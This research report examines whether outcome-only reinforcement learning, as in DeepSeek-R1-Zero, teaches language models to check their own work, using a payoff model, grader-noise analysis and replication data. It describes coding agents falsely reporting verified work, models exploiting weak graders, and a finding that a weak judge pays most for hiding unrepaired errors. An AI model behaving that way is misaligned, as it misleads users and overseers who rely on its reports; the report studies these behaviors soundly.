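# Does training on exactly checked answers teach models to check their own work?

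## The skip-checking argument and the case against it

Large language models first learn to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the behavior in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score often depends only on the outcome, such as a final number or a finished program. Some people argue that a model trained this way can get the highest reward by not checking its own work, which this report calls the skip-checking argument. The standard reply is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on outcomes alone, included more re-checking in its reasoning as training went on.

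Checking is easiest in competition problems. Suppose the task is to add up the real solutions of √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x, a special case of a question that *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example from R1-Zero's training. Squaring twice gives x⁴ − 6x² − x + 6 = 0, which has four real roots that sum to 0, so a model that stops there answers 0. Substituting each root into the original equation shows that only x = 1 satisfies it, because squaring introduced three false roots. A model that checks its roots this way answers 1, and a program that compares the final number with the reference answer rewards only that model.

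*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session with a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands. A user asked for a repair because a database was missing tables. The agent added calls to an initialization routine and reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine was discarding every chunk of SQL, since each began with a comment. The agent had made the edit but only inferred its effect from the code, and one restart was enough to expose the failure. A grader that read only the agent's message would have had no reason to mark it down.

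Coding agents often run tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares four agents. The two whose tool calls the author could parse ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. But the task asked for new tests, so this is weaker evidence that agents check their own work.

### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades each sampled answer, for example by matching it to a reference answer or running tests. For math problems, R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For competition code, a compiler ran the model's program against prepared test cases. The model also received an equally weighted format reward for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags, but neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

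DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several outputs for the same question, 16 in R1-Zero's case, and compares each output's reward with the group's average. The result is the output's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r_i is the reward of output i, r̄ is the group's average reward, and σ_r is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full update also limits how far one step can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of 16 outputs give the right sum for the equation above and 12 give 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

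The formula has no term for checking. If the four right outputs are the ones that substituted the roots, the update makes substitution more likely, along with everything else in those outputs, useful or not. If the grader also accepted 0, all 16 outputs would earn the same reward. Each reward would then equal the group's average, so the group would not push the model toward substitution or away from it. Adding a small penalty for length would favor the outputs that skipped the substitution.

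So the grader matters a great deal. An exact grader passes every correct result and fails every wrong one. A weak grader often passes wrong results or fails right ones, and its false-pass rate is the share of wrong results it passes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "outcome-based" means the reward comes at the end of the attempt, and that the score may come from either an exact-answer check or a learned judge. Even R1-Zero's graders differed in how exact they were. Matching a number against a known solution comes close to exact grading of the result (a lucky guess still passes), whereas a test suite can miss a bug.

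"Checking" could mean self-verification or reflection. Self-verification is work a model does to find out whether its own result is right, by re-deriving it, substituting it, testing it or looking for counterexamples. Reflection is a wider term for any text in which a model returns to its earlier reasoning, whether or not it tests anything. Researchers often count reflection markers, such as "wait" or "recheck", because they are easy to count. In the best-known passage from R1-Zero's training, the model is partway through the general version of the equation above when it writes "Wait, wait", says it will reevaluate the steps, and starts squaring both sides again. This is reflection, and it is also self-verification if the new derivation serves to test the old one. But the printed example ends before any comparison and does not show the model substituting a root into the equation. A model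 can also verify a result without writing "wait", for example by substituting x = 1 into the equation.

### The argument in steps

The skip-checking argument runs as follows.

1. Checking costs effort.
2. The grader sees only the result, or only the model's report of it.
3. A failure that nobody detects often earns the reward anyway.
4. A failure that the model finds and admits does not.
5. Training therefore favors not looking.

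This argument is a reconstruction from views that several researchers hold in part. Ryan Greenblatt comes closest to making it in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He finds agents reluctant to run tests that might reveal flaws in their work, and guesses that seeing a failed test was associated with poor reward in training. He says he is less confident in this observation, and he suspects that bad judgment about testing explains part of the reluctance. He also blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check, so he could accept everything DeepSeek reports about mathematics and keep his view.

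Two studies of developers' sessions with coding agents make a similar argument more cautiously. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that claim to have completed work that is partial or unverified. It suggests, as one possible explanation, that current rewards may favor correct code and completion-oriented responses, while honest self-reporting is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator which credits a stated accomplishment without looking at the records "rewards the report rather than the work", and that training on its scores may reinforce the habit. Both studies drew these hypotheses about training from agents that were already trained, and neither varied a reward to test them.

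Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. Checking uses tokens, tool calls and time, but this effort matters to the argument only where it lowers the reward. R1-Zero's reward had no length term, so a long check could hurt only by running into the cap on output length, which was 32,768 tokens for most of training and 65,536 afterward. Checking can be a greater burden for an agent, since a test may take minutes and may also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work, leaving a spurious failure to investigate.

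Whether undetected failures earn the reward depends on the false-pass rate. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built a training task in which they always do. A model reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns the reward only if a program confirms the failure. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately reward the answer "correct" without any check, to represent bugs that tests miss. On a buggy function, a false "correct" therefore always earns the reward, while an honest attempt earns it only when the counterexample works. The skip-checking argument depends on this asymmetry. However, the functions are other people's code, so the task is an analogy for a model checking its own work.

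If a reward gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for everything else, admitting "I could not make this work" earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls models' incentive to guess when uncertain a key limitation of RLVR. This step of the argument depends on a common reward design, and a developer could instead write a reward that gives some credit for an honest admission.

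The argument's biggest gap comes just before its conclusion. A model that finds a failure can admit it, but it can also repair it. In the algebra problem, the model only has to drop three roots and add the rest. In the database session, it had to find out why a routine discarded its input. Checking is worthwhile if repairs are easy and the grader would have caught the error, but it may not be if repairs mostly fail and the grader seldom catches errors. The conclusion needs assumptions about both repairs and the grader, which the five steps don't supply.

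A model may also not learn the behavior a reward favors, because GRPO can reinforce only behavior that appears in its samples. If a model never skips a check, GRPO cannot reinforce skipping. Similarly, a model will not learn from this signal alone to check a root by substituting it back into the equation if it never does so in the samples.

### The counterexample and its three claims

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model (one that has only been pretrained), without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. Researchers call this zero-RL. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, but did not ask for checks. Guo and colleagues report that responses grew longer and that verification and reflection appeared in them, behaviors that "seemed to emerge organically". If rewarding outcomes alone taught models to skip checking, re-checking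 should have become rarer.

A defender of the skip-checking argument has a ready answer. With a math grader that compares the final number with the known one, an undetected error earns nothing, so the third step is false there and the argument never predicted skipping. But that answer concedes that the trouble comes from bad grading and would shrink as graders improve. People who cite R1-Zero may be defending any of three claims, and they differ a good deal in strength:

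1. Reward for outcomes alone need not suppress checking.
2. Accurate grading is what makes checking pay.
3. The same will hold for agents.

A single training run could show that outcome-only reward need not suppress checking. Its reward would have to ignore the reasoning, and self-verification would have to hold steady or rise. Counts of "wait" would be weak evidence of this, for the reason already given, so someone would have to read the outputs. The run would count even if the base model already checked its answers before reinforcement learning began, because the question is whether training suppresses that habit.

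To show that accurate grading teaches models to check their work, a study would have to account for the checking the base model already does, because checking learned in pretraining was not caused by the grader. The checks would also have to catch errors and lead to repairs, since a check that never changes an answer cannot raise the score. Most importantly, the study would have to train the same model on the same problems with graders that differ only in how many wrong results they accept. R1-Zero is a single run, so it does not provide this comparison. Guo and colleagues do credit a reliable verifier, together with hard questions and enough computing power. They also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. This is an informed judgment about what grading requires, but it does not isolate the effect of grading on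 checking.

A payoff model also has to account for changes in the model's skill during training, so a table of payoffs at the start isn't enough. Bottman and Oblomkov found that two rewards with the same expected payoff at the outset can leave one model honest and another bluffing, because under one of the rewards the model could earn more by improving its counterexamples.

Extending the result to agents requires evidence from agentic tasks, where a model takes many steps using tools and then delivers a result or a report, and R1-Zero does not provide that evidence. Guo and colleagues say that they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because evaluations there take so long. They also say that DeepSeek-R1, the model they developed from R1-Zero's approach, could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. They call it an open challenge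 to scale up their method on tasks that no reliable reward model can evaluate.

Agentic work may well contain many such tasks. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, coding agents build other agents using a few visible cases, and the results are then tested on hidden cases. Among the runs that built from scratch, those that ended development with a score of 90 or more out of 100 delivered agents that averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A grader limited to the visible cases would have given those builders high rewards.

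An agent also has less to check its work against than a model solving an equation, which can substitute x = 1 and see whether it works. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) paired models with different agent software. No setup showed the agent the acceptance criterion during the run, so each agent had to construct its own test. Of 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 reports the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of those runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and attributed it to something outside its own deliverable.

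Those three agents had checked their work, then explained away what they found. Their closing reports read like the others, so reports alone cannot show whether an agent skipped its checks, but logs of the commands it ran can. Connecting the logs with training also requires knowing which failures the grader rewarded during training, and a deployed agent's logs don't record that.

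## When checking raises expected reward

This report uses a small payoff model, made for it with invented numbers, to illustrate how repairs and grading together determine whether checking raises expected reward. The model only compares the average reward each behavior earns.

### A payoff model

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability q, and the model can either submit it or check it first. A check catches a wrong answer with probability d, and the model then corrects it with probability f. A check can also make a right answer wrong, with probability a, for instance through a slip in re-deriving it. Each check reduces the reward by c. The grader passes right answers at rate s and wrong answers at rate e (the false-pass rate), and a pass earns a reward of 1.

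A model that skips the check earns qs + (1 − q)e on average. Checking turns a share (1 − q)df of all answers from wrong to right, and a share qa from right to wrong. An answer that becomes right gains s − e in its chance of passing, and an answer that becomes wrong loses the same amount. So

$$\text{gain from checking} = (s-e)\,[(1-q)df - qa] - c$$

The term in square brackets is the change in accuracy, and the factor s − e converts it into reward. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the same bracketed term to audit any step that revises an answer.

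If q = 0.6, d = f = 0.5, a = 0.02 and c = 0.01, checking repairs 10% of all answers and spoils 1.2%, so accuracy rises from 60% to 68.8%. Under an exact grader (s = 1, e = 0), expected reward changes by 0.088 − 0.01 = +0.078. Under a weak grader that passes 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, it changes by 0.1 × 0.088 − 0.01 = −0.0012. Accuracy rises by the same amount, but checking now slightly lowers expected reward. Checking breaks even when s − e = 0.01/0.088, or about 0.114.

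In this example, the argument for skipping checks holds only if the grader is very weak and checking is penalized (c > 0). With the same weak grader and c = 0, checking raises expected reward by 0.0088. In general, when c = 0, a check that raises accuracy also raises expected reward under any grader that passes right results more often than wrong ones. For R1-Zero, whose reward had no length term, c was probably close to zero.

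### The price of admitting a failure

So far the model submits its answer whether or not it managed a repair. The skip-checking argument also supposes that a model admits the failures it cannot repair, and that an admission earns nothing. In the example, the check catches an error and the repair fails in (1 − q)d(1 − f) = 10% of cases. If the model had submitted those answers without comment, a share e of them would have passed. Admitting them therefore costs

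$$(1-q)\,d\,(1-f)\,e$$

This is 0.085 under the weak grader, about seventy times the loss from checking alone. It is zero under an exact grader, because an undetected failure also gets no reward.

Real graders fall between these two. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives error rates for two graders on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. The middle rows below use these rates in the payoff model, with everything else unchanged.

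| Grader | s | e | Gain from checking | Gain if the model also admits unrepaired failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 | +0.078 | +0.078 |
| Rule-based checker | 0.896 | 0 | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Language-model judge | 0.838 | 0.336 | +0.034 | +0.001 |
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.001 | −0.086 |

The judge is accurate enough that checking raises expected reward, but admitting failures cancels nearly all of the gain. If s stays at 0.95, checking alone lowers expected reward only when the false-pass rate exceeds about 0.84, while checking with admission lowers it once the rate exceeds about 0.39.

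Under the judge, a model earns the most reward by checking its work, repairing what it can, and submitting the rest without mentioning the remaining errors. This is dishonest, but the model still checks its work. Penalizing admissions would discourage checking only if checking also tended to reveal errors to the grader. That could happen if other training has made the model report whatever it finds, or if a failed test stays visible in a log that the grader reads. Otherwise, a weak grader mostly discourages admitting errors.

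A developer can also reward admissions. If an admission earns m, it lowers expected reward by (1 − q)d(1 − f)(e − m), which is zero at m = e. But m has to stay below what a real attempt earns, or the model does best by giving up. The threshold in Bottman and Oblomkov's bug-finding task comes from a similar comparison. An honest attempt earns more on average than a bluff when pr/b > 1, where p is the chance that the counterexample works, r is the reward if it does, and b is the reward for an unchecked "correct".

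### When the check is bad or expensive

Even with an exact grader, checking doesn't always raise expected reward. When s − e = 1, the gain in expected reward is the change in accuracy minus c, the reward deducted for checking. In the example, checking lowers expected reward if c exceeds 0.088. If c stays at 0.01, checking lowers expected reward when it turns more than 15% of right answers into wrong ones.

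Checking can make a model's answers worse. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to answer math problems and then to look for an error and rewrite its solution. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The second attempt fixed wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and spoiled right answers on 15.8%, so in the payoff model df is about 0.10 and a is about 0.30. With an exact grader, the model would have earned more reward by leaving its answers alone. The instruction said there might be an error, which may have encouraged needless changes, so a check that the model starts unprompted could do less damage.

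The worth of a check also depends on how good the first answers are. Setting the bracket above zero gives the condition that Reitich derives:

$$df > \frac{q}{1-q}\,a$$

The multiplier q/(1 − q) rises from 3 when 75% of first answers are right to 19 when 95% are, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. With the invented numbers above and an exact grader, checking stops raising expected reward once q passes about 0.89. Reitich's reanalysis of an older GPT-4 result shows how few errors there can be to fix. One round of self-correction took the model from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine first answers were wrong, so even if the check had fixed all nine, it would have had to spoil 17 right ones to end at 183.

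This is a reason to expect checking to become less valuable during a successful training run, unless the checks also improve. They may well do so, since training can change d, f and a along with q. In the same work by Kumar and colleagues, a method designed to train self-correction cut the share of problems spoiled from 15.8% to 1.4%. But a high correction rate is not enough. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods that corrected many errors still ended with lower accuracy than methods that corrected fewer, and suggests that the methods with more corrections were forcing them.

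The payoff model is too simple in assuming that a model can repair only the errors it detects. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested some older models and found that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, which is consistent with the payoff model (f would be about a third). But Claude detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can evidently fix an answer by solving the problem again, without having flagged the first attempt as wrong. This doesn't change the gain from checking, in which d and f appear only as a product. It does matter for the penalty for admitting failure, since a model cannot admit a failure it never noticed.

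### Noisy graders in *Rate or Fate?*

The factor s − e also determines the outcome in a more general analysis of training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask how large grader error can get before GRPO stops improving a model. They treat each prompt as a small bandit problem, i.e. a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. The options are the model's recurring ways of answering the prompt, some of which lead to right answers and some to wrong ones. Training shifts probability among them.

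Let p now be the total probability of a wrong answer, which is 1 − q in the payoff model. The grader's true-positive rate is s and its false-positive rate is e, and their difference is a statistic called Youden's index, J = s − e. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ(p), so a right answer's expected advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by J/σ(p). In the simplest version, with one right option and one wrong one, the probability of a wrong answer then changes as

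$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives both right and wrong answers, so J alone sets the direction. If J > 0, wrong answers die out. If J = 0, there is no systematic movement, and if J < 0 wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that a noisy but informative grader changes the rate of learning and not its fate, so that at J = 0.5, for example, training needs roughly twice the steps to get to the same place.

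They tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. A test suite decided whether each program was right, and they then randomly flipped its verdicts at rates they chose. They trained the model on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 12.8%.

| J | Right programs passed (s) | Wrong programs passed (e) | Accuracy after training |
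|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The runs clearly show the predicted change of direction at J = 0. The claim that noise doesn't affect where training ends up is harder to judge, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would end. Their analysis also shows that a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which they switched off, makes training settle at an accuracy that depends on J. DeepSeek's version of GRPO includes that penalty, so noise would affect its final accuracy too.

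The two settings with J = 0.3 should be equivalent if J were all that mattered, but false passes did more damage than false failures. The paper links this to its formulas for the end of training, but those predict faster learning for the grader with no false failures, which did worse. The equation above explains it better. At the model's starting accuracy, a grader that passes 70% of wrong programs produces rewards with more than twice the standard deviation of one that fails 70% of right programs. Since σ(p) is in the denominator, learning starts more slowly under the false passes. (With groups of only eight samples the difference shrinks, because most groups under the harsher grader contain no pass at all.)

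*Rate or Fate?* deals with right and wrong answers rather than checking, and its boundary of J = 0 applies to checking only if a check doesn't reduce the reward. If a check reduces the reward by c, however noisy the grader is, the boundary rises to c divided by the change in accuracy, which was 0.114 in the example. When J is between those two values, training with the grader can still improve the model's answers, but the model earns a higher expected reward by skipping the check.

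The analysis also assumes that a grader's mistakes are random, so every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Gupta and Joshi find that models often tolerate random errors well. In one study they cover, a Qwen model scored 75.9% on MATH-500 after training with clean rewards and 72.0% after the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

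Graders also make systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimals with a grader that accepted any wrong answer close enough to the true one. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, and accuracy stopped improving. In the payoff model, e had risen to almost 1, so a check that caught the remaining errors would have earned no extra reward. Measuring the grader's false-pass rate at the start of training would not have revealed this.

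### Why the best-paid behavior may not be the learned one

A behavior is reward-optimal if no other behavior earns more on average. Training may still not find it, because GRPO, like other policy-gradient methods, can reinforce only what the model already samples. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* has the same limitation, since p doesn't change once it is exactly 0 or 1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues on similar grounds that the pretrained model's habits limit which reasoning patterns training can reach.

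In practice, checking is more often rare than absent. If a model checks its answer in one output in a thousand, a group of 16 samples contains a check only about 1.6% of the time, and even then the check may not change the reward. Developers can change the training objective to encourage variety, but *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that a rare, useful behavior gets sampled.

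Even when a behavior is common, its effect on reward must be large enough to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose half of the 16 outputs in each group contain the check from the payoff model, and ignore the penalty for checking. Under the exact grader, checked outputs pass 68.8% of the time and unchecked ones 60%. This difference reaches twice its standard error after about 30 groups. Under the weak grader, the pass rates are 91.9% and 91%, and the difference takes about 1,000 groups to reach that threshold. So even if checking raises expected reward under a weak grader, the model can learn it very slowly, while training is also changing the model in other ways.

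Training also reinforces everything in a rewarded response, whether or not it helped. In the example, 85% of the checked answers that end up right were right before the check, so most of the rewarded checks changed nothing. Training reinforces these checks along with the few that fixed an error. Unchecked right answers receive the same reinforcement, so on average a useless check that carries no penalty becomes neither more nor less likely. It can therefore persist in a model's outputs without improving the answers, which is another reason not to read reflection as self-verification.

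Egashira and colleagues saw this spillover with a grader that passed any output containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as the supposed result, and its accuracy collapsed, even though it could have earned the same reward by adding the word to a sound solution. Training reinforced the way of answering in which the word usually appeared, as well as the word itself.

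Finally, two behaviors can earn the same reward. Kumar and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on their two-attempt task, rewarding the second answer with an exact checker. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon learned to leave its answer unchanged most of the time. They explain that at least two solutions work equally well on the training problems. The model can improve its answer at the second attempt, which raises df in the payoff model, or get it right at the first and leave it, which raises q. The model learned to correct itself only after they kept its first answers close to the original model's for a while, then added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Accuracy then rose from 60.0% at the first attempt to 64.4% at the second. Without the bonus, the improvement was 2.6 points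 instead of 4.4.

That experiment forced a separate second attempt, whereas R1-Zero could check its work before committing to an answer, so checking could help it get the answer right the first time. But in both settings the reward was the same however the model reached a right answer, and this is still true of newer models. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on accuracy alone, then challenged their answers with arguments that came mostly from other models. The trained models gave better first answers, but under challenge they abandoned right answers about as often as before. In a second form of training, each model also argued against its own answer, ruled on that argument and answered again, and was rewarded for a correct ruling as well as for right answers. Models trained this way gave up far fewer right answers. Because the test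 relied mostly on outside challengers, it did not measure self-verification directly. But ruling on an objection to one's own answer is a similar skill, and an exact check of the final answer had not been enough to teach it.

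## What the DeepSeek-R1-Zero training record shows

R1-Zero earned no bonus for correcting an answer. The plain accuracy rewards in the experiments just described also lacked such a bonus and did little to teach self-correction, yet R1-Zero's developers report that it began to check its work. Guo and colleagues describe the run in a *Nature* paper, with most of their evidence about checking in the supplement.

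### The run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Every question went into the same template, which describes an assistant that first thinks about the reasoning process "in the mind" and then answers, with each part between its own tags. Guo and colleagues limited the template to this structure to see how the model's reasoning would develop without hints about its content. Each training step updated the model once, on 32 questions with 16 outputs each. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs.

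During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average human competitor scores 37.8%. On MATH, a problem set with five difficulty levels, the model soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90%. Its responses also grew steadily longer.

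These accuracies include whatever R1-Zero's checks contributed, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from checking and how much from better first attempts.

### How exact the graders were

Guo and colleagues list 80,000 reasoning prompts of four kinds.

| Subject | Prompts | What earned the accuracy reward | How unsound work could still earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The final answer matches the reference | Faulty reasoning reaches the right answer |
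| Code | 17,000 | The program passes all the tests | The tests miss a bug |
| Science | 22,000 | The chosen option is the right one | The model guesses |
| Logic | 15,000 | The option or puzzle answer is right | The model guesses, where there are options |

These numbers are approximate. The supplement's text lists 8,000 bug-fixing problems in addition to the 17,000 programming questions, but its table gives 17,000 as the total for both. Guo and colleagues also say the run made 1.6 passes through the data, which at 32 questions a step implies a dataset of about 208,000 questions. The mix in R1-Zero's own run may therefore have differed from the table.

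The mathematics grader was close to exact partly because DeepSeek excluded proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine, and kept problems that end in a number, an expression or an equation. The run therefore provides little evidence about checking in the parts of mathematics where a program can't simply compare answers. DeepSeek returned to proofs later, with DeepSeekMath-V2.

Each science question had four to eight options. Suppose that sound reasoning always leads to the right option and faulty reasoning leads to a random one. With faulty reasoning, the model earns the reward 12.5% of the time when there are eight options and 25% when there are four. This acts like a false-pass rate of at most 0.25 in the payoff model, so a check with no penalty keeps at least three quarters of the value it has under exact grading. A model that can rule out some options would guess right more often.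 But it can also check its work against the options, since a computed value that matches none of them is probably wrong.

Solutions to the programming questions had to pass hidden tests of correctness and speed. How exact this check is depends on the choice of tests. Guo and colleagues built tests for 7,655 competition problems while preparing data for R1, R1-Zero's successor. The competition sites don't publish their original tests, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The researchers used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. These tests should catch the kinds of mistakes found in those submissions, but a model in training may make new kinds.

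Answer matching is much stricter than the weak grader in the payoff model, which passed 85% of wrong answers. The test suites probably are too, though Guo and colleagues don't report how many wrong programs passed them. R1-Zero's training was therefore not a test of the weak grading that worries proponents of the skip-checking argument.

### What the word counts measure

To track reflection, Guo and colleagues asked three experts to suggest reflective words and merged the suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose gradually during training to between five and seven times its starting level.

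"Wait", by contrast, was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues call this spike an "aha moment", a phrase that an intermediate version of the model also used in one of their examples: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

In this passage, the model starts over on the general form of the equation with three false roots. Its new derivation includes the line √(a + x) = a − x², which can hold only if x² is at most a. For a = 3, this condition rules out two of the three false roots, so the model could have used it as a check. But the published excerpt doesn't show whether the model noticed the condition or what it finally answered.

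The rise in the word count is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues give counts rather than rates, and responses were growing longer. If the amount of text also grew five- to sevenfold, the words became no more common. Several are ordinary words, such as "but" and "however," which join clauses in any prose, and "error" and "check," which programmers use often. Judging by the scales of the published charts, "wait" made up only about a tenth of the total even at its peak, so other words account for most of the rise.

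The spike in "wait" is also harder to interpret because DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, close to when the word became common. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result. They attribute the growth in thinking time to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", but this part of the growth followed their own change to the output limit.

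Under the payoff model, R1-Zero may have checked more because the higher limit made long checks less likely to lose it the reward. But the count might also have risen because outputs got longer while its checking habits stayed the same, and the published charts aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

### Why R1 is weaker evidence

DeepSeek-R1 also re-checks its work, but DeepSeek had trained it on examples of checking. Before R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of "cold-start" examples. To make these, the company generated drafts with R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more to match, and people verified the results. Guo and colleagues say they preferred reasoning that "incorporates reflection and verification".

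Later, R1's developers fine-tuned the base model again on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. In one published example, the task is to find the positive integer n for which √(n⁴ + 289) is an integer. After finding n = 12, the response substitutes it into the formula and gets 145, an integer. This is a clear case of self-verification and better evidence of checking than the "aha moment" excerpt. However, R1 learned from examples like this one by imitation, so its habit of checking can't be credited to the outcome reward alone.

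Guo and colleagues gave R1's reasoning a first-person voice because users find it more engaging, and they acknowledge that this may invite unwarranted trust. They write that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't indicate that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. This caveat concerns R1 rather than R1-Zero, whose reasoning nobody had edited and more often used "we" or no first-person pronoun.

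The stages of R1's training also suggest that examples of reflection cannot replace training on outcomes. After the cold start alone, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 15.6% for the base model and 77.9% for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the shortfall relative to R1-Zero to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%.

### What replications measured

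Other groups soon applied zero-RL to open models. Two of these efforts, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, tracked reflection by counting keywords or judging behaviors, and described it as emerging during training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) later sampled answers from the released models and counted occurrences of "wait". The table gives some of their results on MATH-500 before and after reinforcement learning.

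| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 10.8% | 91.4% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-Small 24B | 21.4% | 75.8% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner, Qwen3 4B | 71.2% | 79.0% | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 RL-Zero, 7B | 52.3% | 84.9% | 5.07 | 12.68 |

Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs whose base models lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and other openings, such as "hold on" and "let me check", didn't take its place. The exception is General-Reasoner, where many uses of "wait" look like real self-corrections, for example "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Open-Reasoner-Zero's model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its gain in accuracy looks larger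 than it would with another prompt, because its base model scored unusually low with the template that Kou and colleagues used. OLMo-3's base model already wrote "wait" often, and reinforcement learning more than doubled its frequency.

Despite these counts, the other 17 models may still have checked some of their work. A model can substitute a root to check it without saying so, and the original studies also looked for words such as "recheck" and "verify". But training on checkable answers evidently doesn't regularly produce the surge of "wait" seen in R1-Zero, and models can improve a great deal without it.

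The subject of the training data also seems to matter. In *SRPO*, Kuaishou's Kwaipilot team (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B separately on mathematics, on code, and on a mixture of the two, using R1-Zero's template and similar rule-based rewards. With only mathematics, responses grew steadily longer and came to include "meticulous step checking and re-examination". With only code, the model got better at programming, but its responses stayed much shorter and contained little explicit reasoning. In one printed example, the reasoning section is empty. Training on the mixture produced some reasoning on mathematics problems and short, direct answers to most programming problems.

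In both subjects a program graded the outcome, so automatic grading was not enough to produce visible checking. One possible reason is that tests pass more wrong results than answer matching does, which would make checking less useful. A model may also catch few bugs by rereading a program it can't run, or the base model may rarely reason before it writes code, which would leave little for training to reinforce. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it relies on response lengths and selected examples rather than counts of checks.

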